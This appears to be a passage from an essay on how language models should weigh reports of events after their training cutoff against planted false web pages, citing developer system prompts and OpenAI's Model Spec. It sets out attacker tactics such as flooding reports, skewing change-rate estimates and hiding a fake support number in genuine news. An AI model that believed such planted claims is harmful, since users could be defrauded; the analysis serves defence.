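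A report of something that happened after a model's training cutoff updates what the model learned rather than contradicting it. If the model stores facts with dates, it has no contradiction to resolve, but it still has to decide whether the report is genuine.

In the preface to a thesis on belief revision that doesn't always accept new information, Fermé jokes that readers can't easily escape the conclusion, because anyone who rejects the proposal has put old information ahead of new.

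### When someone fakes the changes

Belief revision theory is mainly about keeping beliefs consistent. Learning theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is about which strategies lead to true beliefs. Finding such strategies is harder if the truth changes and someone is also faking changes.

Suppose a system receives only a series of reports, each giving a value for the same fact. The true value has been A for a long time, and then k reports in a row give B. Either the fact has changed or an attacker wrote all k reports. The reports are the same in both cases, so the system has to give the same answer. Under any rule, then, the number of false reports in a row that the system can withstand equals the number of true reports it will ignore after a real change.

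Wang and Feizi's vote among monthly models shows this trade-off in practice, since its protection and its delay both last about a year.

A model needs evidence that is harder to fake than the reports themselves. The number of reports is a poor basis for trust because an attacker can post a thousand in an hour. Counting the days on which reports appeared at least forces the attacker to keep posting, and counting independent publishers forces the attacker to deceive or break into several of them. Each method helps only if honest sources can provide the evidence more easily than attackers can.

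Attackers can also interfere with the estimate of c. Karhade's method uses observed values to estimate how quickly each fact changes, and as observations accumulate, a fact's own history counts for more than the average for similar facts. This works well with hospital records. On the open web, someone could publish a different false number for an airline every month, and the system would wrongly infer that the airline's number changes often. If c rose from 0.02 to 0.30, belief in the next planted page would rise from 17% to 81%, even if the system had rejected all the earlier ones. The system should therefore estimate c from confirmed changes, or from similar facts that the attacker can't influence.

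### What developers tell their models

Developers already give their models written rules for some of these judgments. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, dated 1 September 2026, puts the model's reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of June 2026 and tells it to answer as a highly informed person from that month would if talking to someone today. When asked about current office-holders, the model should give its latest information, warn that it may be out of date and recommend a web search. It should neither confirm nor deny events after June that it can't verify without searching.

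The versions for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) contain nearly the same instructions. They should prevent a model from calling true news fake, as Gemini 3 did. A model should start by expecting many things to have changed, as an informed person does when they know that months have passed.

But a model that refuses to judge any claim about later events discards useful information. If a user mentions that Home Depot has a new chief executive, the model could reasonably say that this is plausible and carry on with the task. It should be more skeptical of a claim that gravity has changed.

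These rules don't cover web search. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with search turned off. Willison quotes Claude's description of its own prompt and reports that the guidelines on web search and citations are in separate, unpublished sections.

*Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026), an unofficial transcript from Leaked System Prompts, may show a prompt used with search on. It tells the model to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, however confident the model feels. It also tells the model to use the current year in queries that mention a year, to avoid "overconfident claims about the validity of search results or lack thereof", and to present its findings evenhandedly and leave the user to investigate further.

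If the transcript is genuine, Anthropic relies on searching to keep the model's information current and on cautious wording to keep the model from being taken in by what it finds. This approach is reasonable for disputed news. But when a scammer has planted a telephone number, an evenhanded presentation gives that number more credibility than the evidence supports.

The same transcript has a different rule for memory. If a user asks a direct question about themselves and the answer is in memory, the model "states the fact with no preamble or uncertainty". This suits a fact like the user's graduation date, but it is riskier for their current job or address, which may have changed since the conversation the memory came from.

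Developers can also tell a model about a particular event. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes a notice about a suspension, connected with American export controls, that happened after the model's training data ended. As Willison quotes it, the notice says that the model knows of these events only from the notice, should confirm them if asked, and should check for newer information when it can search. The formula's f is very low here because outsiders can't write to the prompt. But a company can handle only a few events this way and must keep the notices up to date. Willison describes wording that Anthropic removed from the prompt for Opus 4.7 once the model's later cutoff made it unnecessary.

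xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, went further in telling a model what to distrust. In July 2025 its instructions told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", as Fortune (2025) reported. That applies to opinions rather than to facts, and it treats a whole class of sources alike regardless of their record.

In a narrower instruction from that month, quoted by Willison (2025), xAI told Grok to distrust third-party sources on the web and X when answering questions about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to rely on what it already knew. Willison also quotes xAI's explanation that users had asked for Grok's surname and its searches had found a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". Distrusting new pages makes sense here, since jokes about Grok greatly outnumber reliable reports of its preferences. It would work badly for facts about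 Grok that xAI changes after training, unless xAI also put the updated facts in the prompt.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, deals with a related problem. Its core is a "chain of command", which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, puts untrusted data last in this chain, to be ignored by default. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, thezvi quotes the original 2024 rule, which required a model to treat instructions in fetched text as information.

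This rule protects well against a page that tells an agent to send money somewhere. It doesn't help with a false telephone number, which is already only information, because a model can refuse every instruction on a page and still believe everything else on it.

According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, explicit instructions override implicit ones within each level of the chain of command, and then later instructions override earlier ones. Letting the newest instruction win is safe here because only the user can write the user's instructions, and people are entitled to change their minds. The same rule is dangerous for facts on the open web, where anyone can write the newest page.

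### Three policies on newness

The argument for generally favouring new information is that a model's knowledge gets older every day, so c rises for every fact that can change. This fits Pham and Tran's advice to assume that, for such facts, fetched text is right at least 90% of the time. Newer pages can also expose older fakes, as they did with the hot dog hoax.

Most new pages are honest, but a policy for weighing new claims matters only when a page contradicts the model's answer. Planted pages can be much more common among those contradictions than among new pages overall. Suppose 100 of 10,000 new pages are planted, and all 100 contradict what the model knows. If 1% of the 9,900 honest pages report a real change, that adds another 99 contradictions. About half of the contradictions are then planted, even though 99% of the pages are honest.

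One argument for a general lean against new information is that nobody has had time to correct a page published this morning. The old answer has also survived for longer, and Karhade found that most kinds of facts become less likely to be replaced the longer they last. Being fooled by a scammer often does more harm than being out of date. But a false claim also survives if nobody checks it, and attackers can make a claim look established by buying an old domain or waiting. A system that discounts all new reports will also be wrong about every recent change.

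Both policies also risk counting the same evidence twice. If the estimate of f already allows for the lack of time to correct a new page, there's no reason to subtract more because the page is new. The table shows what happens if a system multiplies or divides the odds by 5 for every new page:

| Policy | New chief executive | New support number |
|---|---|---|
| Lean towards new pages | 98% | 51% |
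| No fixed lean | 91% | 17% |
| Lean against new pages | 67% | 4% |

Leaning towards or against new pages makes one of the model's beliefs more reasonable for practical purposes and the other less so. A model that leans towards them will judge the scammer's number as likely to be right as wrong, while one that leans against them will doubt ordinary business news.

Alternatively, age could count only through c, r and f. The strongest objection is that models may estimate these badly, in which case a crude rule could do better. A model that greatly underestimates c will reject true news even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

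Developers could answer this objection by setting separate defaults for different kinds of claims. A model could readily accept a new report about who holds an office or the score of a game. If a report changes payment details, a telephone number or a download link, the model could keep the old value until a source that outsiders can't easily edit confirms the new one. These defaults don't require precise probabilities, and developers could adjust them as they learn which claims attackers plant.

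Attackers would then try to disguise one kind of claim as another, for example by putting a false customer support phone number in a news story about an airline's new chief executive. To guard against this, a system should choose the default for each claim based on what the user might do with it. It could report the appointment but refuse to pass on the phone number.
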